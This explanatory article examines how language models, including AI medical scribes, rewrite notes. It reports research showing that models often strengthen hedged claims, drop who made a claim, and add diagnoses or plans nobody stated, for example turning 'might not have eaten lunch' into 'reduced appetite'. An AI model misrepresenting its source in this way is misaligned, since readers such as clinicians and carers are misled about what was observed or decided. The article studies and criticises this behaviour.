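# How language models turn plain observations into confident professional conclusions

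## What changes when a plain note is rewritten in professional language?

People increasingly use language models, which are programs that generate text, to rewrite their notes and summaries. A support worker pastes in rough notes from a shift and asks for something fit for the file. A researcher asks for a more polished summary of a tentative finding. In medicine, software called an AI scribe listens to a consultation, or reads its transcript, and drafts the professional note for the clinician to check and sign.

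The user usually wants a change of register, the style of language suited to a setting. But a rewrite can also change a statement's epistemic status, which is what it conveys about who is making the claim, on what basis and how confidently, and whether it concerns something done, planned or only considered. The two changes tend to occur together, and the change in register is so visible that the change in epistemic status is easy to miss.

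Here is a constructed note. Tom is fictional, and the writer is an imagined support worker.

> Tom walked up and down the hall for about twenty minutes. He said the neighbours were listening. He might not have eaten lunch.

And here are two constructed rewrites, set beside it phrase by phrase.

| Plain note | Inflated rewrite | Faithful professional rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| walked up and down the hall for about twenty minutes | agitated | paced the hallway for approximately 20 minutes |
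| said the neighbours were listening | with paranoid ideation | stated that neighbours were listening |
| might not have eaten lunch | and reduced appetite | lunch intake not confirmed |

Both versions would pass as clinical prose. In the faithful version, "walked up and down" becomes "paced", "hall" becomes "hallway" and "about" becomes "approximately". "Paced" faintly suggests a restlessness that the original lacks, but the estimate is still an estimate, and anyone else who stood in that hall could agree or disagree with it. The other version replaces the walking with "agitated", a state inferred from it, and drops the hallway and the twenty minutes. Tom may well have been agitated, but he may also have had a stiff back, been expecting a phone call, or been on a medicine that makes it hard to sit still. A reader can weigh those possibilities from the plain note, but wouldn't know from "agitated"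 alone that there were any to weigh.

Replacing "said" with "stated" changes little except the formality, and the note still attributes the claim to Tom. "Paranoid ideation" turns his remark into a finding about him. It also commits the writer to three claims the support worker never made: that the neighbours were not listening, that Tom sincerely believed they were (he could have been grumbling about thin walls), and that his belief fits a psychiatric category.

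The lunch sentence changes the most. To turn "might not have eaten lunch" into "reduced appetite", a writer has to assume that Tom skipped the meal, treat one missed meal as a decline from his usual level, and attribute that decline to a lack of hunger rather than a late breakfast or an empty fridge. "Lunch intake not confirmed" requires none of these assumptions. If anything, it is slightly weaker than the original, because "might not have" suggests that the support worker had some reason for doubt. "May not have eaten lunch" would be closer.

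The change in grammar also makes it easier to lose attribution and uncertainty. The inflated version is a noun phrase with no main verb, so it has no obvious place for words like "said" and "might". A writer who wants to keep the uncertainty has to remember to add "possible" before "paranoid ideation".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report on an enlarged empty space behind the breastbone. The radiologist had offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) as one of several possible explanations. When Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it dropped the "possibly" and attributed the space to COPD. The researchers point out that a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early. They also measured how often models make this kind of change.

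### The four parts of epistemic status

A claim's epistemic status has four parts, and a rewrite can distort one without changing the others. The source is the person who vouches for the claim. The basis is the evidence or reasoning behind it, such as sight, a measurement, another person's word or a chain of reasoning. Certainty is how firmly the writer commits to the claim. The fourth part is whether the thing described has happened or someone is only planning, advising or considering it.

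Linguists have studied most of this under other names. In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, de Haan distinguishes evidentiality, which concerns the evidence a speaker has for a statement, from epistemic modality, which concerns how confident the speaker is in it. Source and basis fall under evidentiality, while certainty falls under epistemic modality. De Haan calls evidence direct when the speaker perceived the event, and indirect when the speaker inferred it from physical traces or heard about it from someone else.

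The note about Tom mixes different kinds of evidence. The support worker saw the pacing directly. In the second sentence, the worker heard Tom speak, but Tom is the only source for the claim that the neighbours were listening. The note gives no basis for the statement about lunch. The worker may have seen a full plate on the table, or Tom may have mentioned it. A faithful rewrite leaves the basis unstated.

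Many languages build such distinctions into their grammar. Of the 418 in de Haan's survey, 237 have grammatical markers of evidence. A Turkish speaker reporting that Ahmet came uses the ending *-di* if they witnessed his arrival and *-miş* if they learned of it some other way. English has no such endings and relies on ordinary words and phrases like "reportedly", "the patient reports" or "on examination", which an editor can delete without making the sentence ungrammatical. "Neighbours were listening" is still a complete sentence without "the patient reports", but the writer is now making the claim instead of the patient.

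How certain an English sentence sounds depends heavily on hedges, words or phrases that lower the writer's commitment to a claim. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, give "may" and "cannot rule out" among their examples, and contrast "the patient has viral infection" with "the patient likely has viral infection". To find hedges in clinical notes, they merged two existing word lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers labelled 386 of these as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain (such as "definitely") and 104 as neutral. The imbalance comes partly from how people compile lists of hedges, but also fits the way English works, since a writer who is sure seldom needs a special word to show it and can just write "has".

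Deleting a hedge changes the meaning of a note. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* defines labels for whether a clinical event is present, negated, possible or conditional, and notes that an event with no explicit marker probably counts as present. Under that convention, removing "possible" from a diagnosis leaves an assertion that the patient has it.

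Source and certainty are separate in principle, but the words used to attribute a statement can also affect how certain it sounds. Belem and colleagues group hedges, attributions such as "according to", and verbs like "suggest" and "appear" together as epistemic markers, since all of them help a reader tell the established from the tentative. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), a study of some 13 million clinical notes, treated "claims", "insists" and "adamant" as words that can cast doubt on a patient's sincerity. It counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" but left out "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the patient sound demanding but not untruthful. It also left out plainer evidential phrases, because clinicians often use them with no explicit doubt in mind. That is a fair reason for preferring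 "stated" in Tom's case, since "Tom claims that neighbours were listening" would keep him as the source but encourage the reader to doubt him. Even "stated" is not entirely neutral, since Beach and colleagues also describe how many such phrases together can make a patient's history read as hearsay.

People have long had a habit of losing the source, too. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a 2023 study of emergency department assessments, mentions a patient whose suicide attempt became "impulsive" in the retelling, although she did not agree. Such recharacterisations are likely to go uncontested in a medical file, according to the study.

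The remaining part is whether something was done or only planned. This corresponds roughly to what linguists call realis and irrealis: realis presents events as actual, and irrealis presents them as future, hypothetical or in question. Tom's note contains no plans, but suppose it had ended "will ring his GP about the tablets" and the rewrite had "GP contacted regarding medication". The next person on shift would think the call had been made and would not make it, even though the rewrite removed no hedge and left Tom's health no more or less certain than before. This is modality hardening, which means recording something planned, optional or possible as done, chosen or actual.

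A single sentence in a note can convey who made a judgement, how certain they were, and whether test results were available. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) has an example in which an old-age psychiatry team "suspects this might be dementia" while a CT scan is pending. The professional-sounding rewrite "Dementia, confirmed on CT" would attribute the judgement to the scan instead of the team, turn a suspicion into a confirmed diagnosis, and imply that the scan result was already available.

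### Reports, inferences and judgements

The difference between "paced" and "agitated" fits a distinction in S. I. Hayakawa's *Language in Thought and Action* (1949), which divides statements into reports, inferences and judgements. A report is something others can verify, and it excludes inferences and judgements as far as possible. An inference is "a statement about the unknown made on the basis of the known". A judgement expresses the writer's approval or disapproval.

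Hayakawa's example of an inference is "He was angry". The reports underneath it are that the man pounded his fist on the table, swore, and threw the telephone directory at his stenographer. Hayakawa thought the inference fairly safe in that case, and still wanted the reader to notice that it was one. "Agitated" stands to Tom's pacing as "angry" stands to the telephone directory, with a good deal less underneath. A judgement would be "Tom was being difficult". (Clinicians use "clinical judgement" for their diagnostic conclusions. In Hayakawa's terms those are inferences.)

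Inference is still legitimate. Hayakawa pointed out that some whole sciences, such as geology, consist mainly of inferences, and that a good mechanic can tell a great deal about an engine by listening to it. Clinicians also have good reasons to write down more than they saw. A report, meanwhile, can be false. Hayakawa counts "Water freezes at 10° Centigrade" as a report, though a wrong one, because he separates reports from inferences by the kind of statement, not its accuracy.

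It also doesn't prevent the selection of details from misleading the reader. Hayakawa described the same man twice, first with torn shoes and a grimy face, then with clear eyes and a small terrier at his heels. Neither description contains an explicit judgement, but they give very different impressions of him. If the support worker had also written that Tom laughed at the television all afternoon, a rewrite that kept the pacing and the neighbours but left out the laughter could mislead even if every phrase were faithful to the note.

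A more basic objection is that no observation is free of interpretation. Philosophers of science call this theory-ladenness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) reports growing agreement that theory and observation are entangled. Even a thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain beliefs about thermometers are true. Expectations also shape perception. In 1875, Arthur Worthington studied splashing drops by drawing what he saw in flashes of light, and he drew neat, symmetrical splashes. When he turned to photography in 1894, he found irregular splats. He then went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes but set them aside as accidents.

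Writing that Tom "walked up and down" already assumes that his movements were one continuing activity. The support worker noticed the walking and the remark about neighbours but did not write down the colour of his jumper, presumably because of a prior idea about what matters.

Hayakawa would have accepted most of this, since he warned that the distinctions are not always clear-cut and called complete impartiality unattainable in everyday language. Indiana University Libraries describe a presentation in which he went further and treated what we know of the objective world as an abstraction from sensory data. On that view, even the plainest report is an abstraction. Problems start when nobody can trace a more abstract statement back to the less abstract ones it came from.

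In the encyclopedia's example, an investigator looking at a feverish patient might report red spots, measles symptoms, or measles. Which report is justified depends on what the investigator has agreed to count as a case. All three involve concepts, but some commit the investigator to more than others. Theory's influence on what people notice is also, according to the encyclopedia, "neither inevitable nor irremediable". Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what burning was, yet they recorded the same water levels in the same kind of apparatus.

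Observation and inference therefore differ in degree, which is enough for checking a rewrite. "Paced the hallway for approximately 20 minutes" only has to contain no more interpretation than "walked up and down the hall for about twenty minutes." A practical test is whether readers can still tell what was observed. They can't work out that Tom paced if the rewrite says only that he was "agitated," although they could conclude that he was agitated from a description of the pacing.

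### Faithful, true, calibrated

Suppose a psychiatrist sees Tom the following week and concludes that he does have paranoid ideation. The inflated rewrite would have been right on that point, but it was still a bad rewrite. The support worker had not reached that conclusion or recorded anything that would establish it, and anyone who read the file in the meantime would have thought the worker had.

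Faithfulness is the degree to which a generated text is supported by its source, whether or not the source is true. A faithful rewrite can also be false. If the support worker misjudged the time and Tom had been walking for forty minutes, the faithful rewrite repeats the mistake. Correcting it would be worthwhile, but the model has no witness or clock to check the time against.

A third property is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80 per cent confident in its claims, about 80 per cent of them are correct. If a model trained on many psychiatric records put the chance of paranoia at 80 per cent when someone talks about listening neighbours, and that figure were accurate, writing "paranoid ideation" into Tom's note would still be unfaithful. "Probable paranoid ideation" would be unfaithful too, because the reader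 would take the model's estimate for the support worker's.

Belem and colleagues make the same distinctions. They treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration, and they use the term epistemic faithfulness for preserving the degree of certainty along with the content. They want to estimate the certainty expressed in the model's output minus the certainty expressed in the source. A positive difference is certainty inflation and a negative one is deflation. A checker needs only the two texts, because the difference doesn't depend on the patient's actual condition or the model's internal confidence.

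People who label clinical documents by hand follow a similar rule. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, annotators use the tag "Suspected" when the document's writer suspects a syndrome. When they are unsure themselves what to mark, they use a separate "Low confidence" attribute, so that their doubts are not mistaken for the writer's.

### AI scribes and the SOAP note

Most of the evidence about such rewriting comes from medical documentation, partly because AI scribes now produce it in bulk. Zhou and colleagues describe these scribes as systems that combine speech recognition with a generative model to turn a conversation into a draft, which clinicians revise before it enters the record. University of California Health began piloting two commercial scribes in outpatient clinics in late 2023.

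A scribe has to change register because patients and doctors mostly talk in lay language, but it can do this without raising certainty. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine", and suggest that ordinary conversation may contain the standard clinical hedges less consistently than written notes do. "Low suspicion for pneumonia" is professional language that still expresses uncertainty, so dropping a "might" does not make a note sound more like a doctor's.

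Many medical notes use the SOAP format, which stands for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. These sections hold, in order, what the patient says, the findings from examination and tests, the clinician's conclusions, and what should happen next. A statement's section therefore shows what kind of claim it is. Tom's remark about the neighbours belongs under Subjective. "Possible paranoid ideation" could go under Assessment if a clinician had considered it, and a call to the GP that nobody has made yet goes under Plan.

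Where a statement appears in the note therefore matters as much as its wording. Say the support worker brings Tom to the surgery and describes the pacing to the doctor, who has not seen it, while a scribe listens. If the scribe files "paced the hallway for approximately 20 minutes" under Objective, the words are faithful to the support worker's account, but the note now presents it as the doctor's own observation.

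## When may a professional note say more than its source did?

Doctors don't always tell the patient the conclusions they write in the Assessment section, so a note containing only what people said aloud would often be a poor one. Diagnosing Tom was not part of the support worker's job, but it might well be part of a psychiatrist's. A checker that counts every addition as an error will therefore flag much normal medical writing.

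In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) turn this into an argument about how to grade AI scribes. They work for Augnito, which sells scribe software and so has a stake in how people count scribes' errors, but the argument should be judged on its merits. They say that writing a clinical note means interpreting the conversation rather than transcribing it. The writer translates lay language into medical terms, sums up normal findings in stock phrases, and works out what the symptoms point to. A strict checker treats anything missing from the transcript as a hallucination (generated content that the source does not support), so it marks down good notes along with bad ones. They also worry that developers who tune a model to score well on such a checker may teach it to leave out reasoning that the next doctor needs.

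### From direct statement to contradiction

Vachhani and colleagues sort the claims in a note into five tiers, with the second split in two.

| Tier | Relation to the source | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | "pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Brand name for generic name, or the reverse | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
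| 3 | Inference | burning upper stomach pain and antacid use become "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) | Supported |
| 4 | Overreach | "no family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | a patient who denies alcohol gets an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

The example for tier 4 is also a contradiction, since the patient has just ruled out any family history. A bigger difficulty is the gap between tiers 3 and 4. Vachhani and colleagues call tier 4 "overreach" but reserve it for claims with no inferential basis, so there is no obvious place for a guess that has some basis but not enough.

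The paper tested its argument on 100 anonymised consultations from specialties including cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. A language model wrote a SOAP note for each, and an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades texts in place of a person, checked the notes under two sets of instructions. The literal version marked a claim as hallucinated if nobody had directly stated it. The inference-aware version first searched all the facts from the consultation for a mention, synonym or paraphrase of the claim. If it found none, it marked the claim as hallucinated unless the claim was a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a more technical term for something stated. This version could also consult standard lists of clinical terms, diagnoses and drug names.

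On average, the literal judge flagged 35.2 per cent of claims and the inference-aware judge flagged 9.1 per cent. The notes were the same each time, so the whole drop came from changing the judge. Human annotators flagged 10.4 per cent.

The literal judge rejected some wording that was plainly fine. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because he had called his tablets by their brand name, Zestril. Vachhani and colleagues are right on this point, because a checker that can't recognise such changes of register is no use for medical notes.

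But the literal judge also flagged diagnoses that no doctor had mentioned. The paper does not separate the two in its totals, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent came from accepting synonyms and how much from accepting inferences. The close match with the human figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge and a doctor could each flag about one claim in ten and disagree about which ones. Vachhani and colleagues compare averages but do not report how often the judge and annotators agreed on individual claims, and they name only one doctor as having verified the notes.

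### A consultation without a diagnosis

The paper prints one full consultation beside the note a model wrote from it. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after eating. He has taken ibuprofen for his knee almost every day for six months. The doctor presses on his abdomen and finds it tender, stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining, and orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis. When the man asks whether it is serious, the doctor replies that they will need to do some tests.

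| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| the pain "sometimes wakes me up" | "frequently awakening him from sleep" |
| took ibuprofen with food "sometimes, but not always" | "often without food" |
| smoked for about fifteen years | 15 pack-year history |
| father had "stomach problems, ulcers I" (the line breaks off) | family history "significant for peptic ulcer disease" |
| doctor stops the ibuprofen "for now" | "Discontinue ibuprofen immediately" |
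| doctor orders a test for a possible cause of ulcers | "Peptic ulcer disease" |

The smoking entry is the clearest error. A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so fifteen years of smoking comes to 15 pack-years only if the man smoked exactly a pack a day, and nobody asked him how much he smoked. At half a pack a day the figure would be 7.5, and at two packs it would be 30. Doctors use pack-years to decide whom to screen for lung cancer, and the next one to open this file will see a precise number with no sign that a model assumed the daily amount.

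The inference-aware judge must reject any specific medication, dose, frequency or duration that has no equivalent in the facts. This rule should help here, but "about fifteen years" looks very much like an equivalent of "15 pack-year", so the judge may well accept it as a match.

The father's ulcers are a subtler case. People often end a sentence like that one with "I think", and if this man did, the note leaves out his doubt. It also turns "stomach problems, ulcers" into a named disease and describes the history as significant. Vachhani and colleagues list the family history among their reasons for considering the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease a valid inference, so what may be a half-remembered remark about the man's father helps support a firm diagnosis of the son.

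That diagnosis is still a sensible guess. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, the pain fits, and the doctor evidently suspected one, or would not have ordered the test. But acid reflux or an inflamed stomach lining could cause much the same symptoms, and the test results were not back. The note's Assessment reads "Peptic ulcer disease; rule out H. pylori co-infection; gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD); hypertension." It lists the ulcer, a hypothesis about three weeks of pain, in the same form as hypertension, which is already in the man's chart and which he takes tablets for. Only the bacterium gets a "rule out", which is how clinicians mark something they still need to exclude.

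Some doctors surely treat a new diagnosis in an Assessment as provisional until the tests come back, especially if they see the breath test listed in the Plan just below. But someone copying this diagnosis into a referral letter or a problem list will probably copy only its three words and leave out the breath test.

Vachhani and colleagues tend to describe these inferences more cautiously than the note does. They defend ulcer disease and reflux as "working diagnoses" in their introduction, approve "Likely PUD" in their table of tiers, and accept reflux in this note because it is a valid differential, meaning one of several candidate explanations. These descriptions are reasonable, but the model didn't write any of them. The judge's steps don't include checking whether a "likely" in the evidence is still there in the claim, so "Likely peptic ulcer disease" and "Peptic ulcer disease" both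 pass.

Similarly, the note lists "Alert, in no acute distress" under Objective. The judge is allowed to accept that phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal. It accepted the phrase on that ground, but the transcript contains no pulse, temperature or blood pressure reading. Although the man probably looked well, the note presents an examination finding that nobody reported.

The paper's evidence that the inference-aware judge still catches real fabrications is two claims that both judges rejected: a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither is in the printed note, and both are easy to catch because nothing in the conversation resembles them. The pack-years are a harder and more realistic test, since a model that has just read that a patient smoked for fifteen years is more likely to write "15 pack-year" than to invent a family history of cancer.

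### Whether it is reasonable, whether it is marked, and whose it is

The term "supported" is too broad in this scheme. Someone checking an inference in a note needs to know whether it is reasonable, whether the note marks it as an inference, and whose inference it is. The inference-aware judge evaluates only whether it is reasonable.

Failing to mark an inference as an inference is the easiest problem to fix. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease, *H. pylori* test pending" is as professional as the original and keeps all of its clinical value. It also addresses the worry about suppressing medical reasoning, because the reasoning is still there. A checker could require the word "suspected" and still accept "emesis" or "lisinopril".

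However, hedging a diagnosis doesn't show who suspected it, and writing "probable paranoid ideation" in Tom's note wouldn't have either. The doctor may have suspected an ulcer, or may have thought reflux more likely and ordered the breath test to be thorough. We can't tell which from the transcript or from a list of standard diagnoses.

The best example in favour of letting a model infer comes from the same consultation. The man once got a rash from penicillin. Standard treatment for *H. pylori* includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, so the note's Plan specifies a non-penicillin treatment if the test is positive. The literal judge flagged this, but the inference is sound, and most doctors would be glad of it because it connects two facts from different parts of the conversation and could spare the man a bad reaction.

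Doctors might be less glad to find a suggestion in the Plan, as though they had already decided on it. The Plan also includes "Consider gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy" if symptoms persist, and the doctor mentioned neither. The judge accepted the referral because clinical guidelines recommend one for patients who don't improve. But a guideline describes what doctors in general should do, and colleagues read a Plan to find out what this doctor intends. If the man comes back in a month still in pain, a receptionist or a locum could reasonably tell him that his doctor had been considering an endoscopy. A scribe could offer the same ideas to the doctor as suggestions outside the note.

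When a doctor reviews and signs a note, any inference the doctor noticed and agreed with becomes the doctor's own. The signature is usually said to cover every inference in the note, but this is less convincing for those that look like a record of the conversation, because the doctor has no particular reason to stop and think about them.

### What professional rules require

Professions that keep files on people have long faced this question, and their rules mostly allow inference if readers can recognise it. Under the British Association of Social Workers' guidance, *Recording in children's social work* (2020), a record can contain both fact and opinion, but "It must be clear what is fact and what is opinion." In the north of England, Wakefield Council's procedures for adult social care, *Recording and keeping records*, require staff to distinguish facts from opinions, assessments and judgements.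 Anyone reading the file should also be able to see quickly who made a decision, and how or why. These two requirements closely match marking an inference and showing whose it is.

UK data protection guidance applies the same thinking to diagnosis. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, describes an initial diagnosis as an informed opinion. If later tests prove it wrong, the record is still accurate because it reflects what the doctor thought at the time. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* applies this to opinions generally, provided the record makes clear that they are opinions and, where appropriate, whose they are. How much weight an opinion deserves depends on its holder's experience and reliability and on what they based it on.

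If a doctor believed a man's burning stomach pain came from an ulcer and wrote that in his file, the file accurately records the doctor's opinion even if the pain turns out to be reflux. But if a language model added the ulcer and the doctor never thought the man had one, the file misrepresents the doctor's opinion, even if the man does have an ulcer.

### Where regulators draw the line

Medical device regulators also face this question when they decide whether a scribe is office software or a medical device that must meet safety requirements before it can be sold. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency makes that decision. Under the July version of its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for the clinician to review, with no information beyond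 what the participants discussed. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device. If the maker intends clinicians to rely on the scribe's estimate of whether a patient has a disease, the scribe needs certification from an outside body.

One of the agency's examples, directly relevant to tier 3, is a scribe that proposes clinical codes, the standard labels that health services use for conditions. The scribe counts as administrative software as long as it matches codes to terms that someone explicitly mentioned and does not deduce diagnoses from implicit information. The model can fairly be said to have made such a deduction when it wrote "Peptic ulcer disease".

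Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses even stricter wording. A scribe stays outside device regulation if it adds no clinical content that the health professional did not explicitly state. Under that wording, a scribe adds content if it records an ulcer in the doctor's assessment only because the patient said "I reckon it's an ulcer". A scribe that generates clinical conclusions or assessments is likely to be a device. The TGA counts investigations and follow-up recommendations that the practitioner did not identify among those outputs, and the endoscopy seems to be one.

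*Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a TGA presentation (Harradine, 2026), classes correcting grammar and standardising language as administrative. It excludes differential diagnoses from that category, along with diagnoses that did not come up in the consultation. If a scribe wrote "possible ulcer" when nobody had mentioned an ulcer, the word "possible" would make the uncertainty clearer, but the scribe would still be proposing a diagnosis.

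So Vachhani and colleagues want a judge to accept roughly the same inferences that, for these regulators, start to make software a medical device. The positions don't strictly contradict each other. Regulators permit software that suggests diagnoses but want evidence that it does so safely, and a method for scoring notes doesn't determine how they would classify a particular product. Still, a company would struggle to claim that its scribe only summarises if it also graded the scribe as correct for adding diagnoses that nobody had stated.

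Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends. The MHRA judges this by the product's labelling, instructions and advertising. Unintended outputs do not by themselves give the product a new purpose, although manufacturers should design it to behave as described. If "Peptic ulcer disease" comes from a button marked "insights", the product is a device, even with a disclaimer beside the button. If the same words appear in a summary by accident, the product may still be ordinary software with a fault. In one of the agency's examples, a scribe that only summarises is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis".

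The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects to this. It fears that regulators will treat similar tools differently because they are marketed differently, and it calls scribes "inference machines" because even a plain summary involves judgements about what matters. That is hard to deny, since a summary of this consultation that left out the ibuprofen would steer the next doctor away from an ulcer even though it added nothing false. The previous British position was stricter on this point. The law firm Burges Salmon explained in *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* that any output other than a verbatim transcript made a scribe a medical device if health professionals used that output for a medical purpose. The RCP also expects individual clinicians and hospitals to take more of the blame for errors now. NHS England and the MHRA reminded hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device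 regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving whatever a scribe generates before relying on it for patient care.

David Braue reported in Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) that the TGA had reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes in Australia. It found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices and two were unlikely to be devices, and it needed more information on the other two. These figures don't measure how often a diagnosis that nobody spoke ends up in a note. In August, the agency's product quality head, Tracey Duffy, announced a move from discussion to compliance action. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), Duffy is targeting suppliers whose scribes operate as medical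 devices without approval.

Both regulators test for new content, but a note can change how certain a claim is without adding any. Suppose the doctor had told the man "this could be an ulcer" and the scribe had written "Peptic ulcer disease". The doctor did raise the diagnosis, so a scribe that matched a clinical code to it would be matching an explicitly mentioned term, even though the note omits "could be". NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closer to addressing this problem. It warns that a scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis, and lists this among the risks that organisations adopting scribes should manage, alongside trouble with regional accents and gaps in the record.

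## How often do models make a tentative statement sound more certain?

Belem and colleagues tested how often models change a claim's certainty when they rewrite it. They used single sentences, which leave little room for adding or dropping anything else, and took 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for uncertain wording such as "suggests" or "compatible with", so that sample contains more hedges than ordinary reports do.

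Five models each wrote a plain paraphrase of every sentence. They also rewrote the science sentences to suit The New York Times and the radiology sentences in simpler language for a patient. Three of the models were smaller, cheaper versions of commercial systems (gpt-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and two were free to download (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B). Nobody asked the models for professional language, so the plain paraphrases come closest to what the support worker wanted for Tom's note.

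### How the score works

If c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the certainty difference for each pair is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero, and it has an upward and a downward part:

CD = CD↑ + CD↓ = (share with δ > 0) + (share with δ < 0)

If a model rewrites 100 sentences, strengthens 30 and weakens 15, its CD is 45 per cent and its inflation-to-deflation ratio is 2. Averaging the differences instead would let strengthened and weakened sentences cancel out.

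Nobody can read c directly off a sentence, so the researchers had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts with no label to show which was the original. It chose among five answers, from one text being clearly more confident, through no clear difference, to the other being clearly more confident. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its two answers pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as unchanged. (In a check with 129 people, its answers tracked average opinion at least as well as a typical person's did.)

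### Rates by task

These are the CD rates for each model and task, in per cent.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

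Models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 37.5 to 64 per cent of plain paraphrases, even though the request didn't call for it. The rate rose for every model when the task was to write for a newspaper, and it rose most for Claude Haiku 4.5. One source sentence about using growth factors to make amputation wounds regenerate began "These studies provide evidence that". Haiku changed this to "Scientists have discovered that", while gpt-5.4-nano kept the original opening almost word for word.

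The radiology rates are lower, and for four of the five models they are lowest for the simplified versions. This is slightly surprising because explaining a scan to a patient usually changes more words than paraphrasing the findings. The reason may be that the simplifying prompt included instructions to add no interpretations and omit no medically important details, while the paraphrasing prompt included only a request for a one-sentence paraphrase. The experiment did not test the effect of this difference separately.

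These figures include every detectable shift, however slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs at the far ends of the judge's scale, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 per cent. An older kind of classifier, which scores each text separately, also gave lower rates, of 28.7 to 41.8 per cent for news and 6 to 13 per cent for radiology paraphrases. Users of these models can therefore expect frequent small shifts and an occasional large one. In one of the large shifts, a sentence saying that the heart's outline on an X-ray "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range, became "The heart is a normal size."

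### Firmer more often than weaker

Most of the models strengthened 1.5 to 2 sentences for every one they weakened. On the science tasks, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened about as many as they weakened, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. On radiology, gpt-5.4-nano strengthened three sentences for every one it weakened, and Llama strengthened 0.6.

According to the older classifier, Llama strengthened 11.8 per cent of its radiology paraphrases and weakened only 1.2 per cent. The classifier's errors may have affected this result. In the researchers' trials on scientific sentences, it detected deliberate weakening but often missed strengthening. It therefore seems unlikely to have missed many weakened sentences here, though radiology could be different.

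A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than to become weaker, so the choice of sentences could have produced some of this imbalance. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. On science, four of the five models, all but gpt-5.4-nano, strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain sentences and weakened 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. On radiology, the models strengthened 25 to 30 per cent of the uncertain sentences and weakened fewer than 16 per cent of the certain ones, with Llama again the exception.

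Many of the changes simply delete a hedge. In one paper, peer influence "appears to be" among the factors behind antibiotic prescribing, but Haiku wrote that the decision to prescribe "is heavily influenced" by colleagues' opinions. Other changes turn a conditional statement into a definite one. Another paper concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Haiku wrote that the regimen "significantly reduced" it, which reads like a measured result.

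Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about 20 per cent of the scientific sentences that were already among the most confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a sentence about the effects of a single meal. The original had no hedge to remove, so the removal of hedges can't explain every case.

### Larger models

One might hope that this is a weakness of small models. Belem and colleagues repeated the news task and the radiology paraphrase with larger models from the three commercial families. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model strengthened and weakened. (The weakened figures are total CD minus the upward part.)

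| Model | News: strengthened | News: weakened | Radiology: strengthened | Radiology: weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
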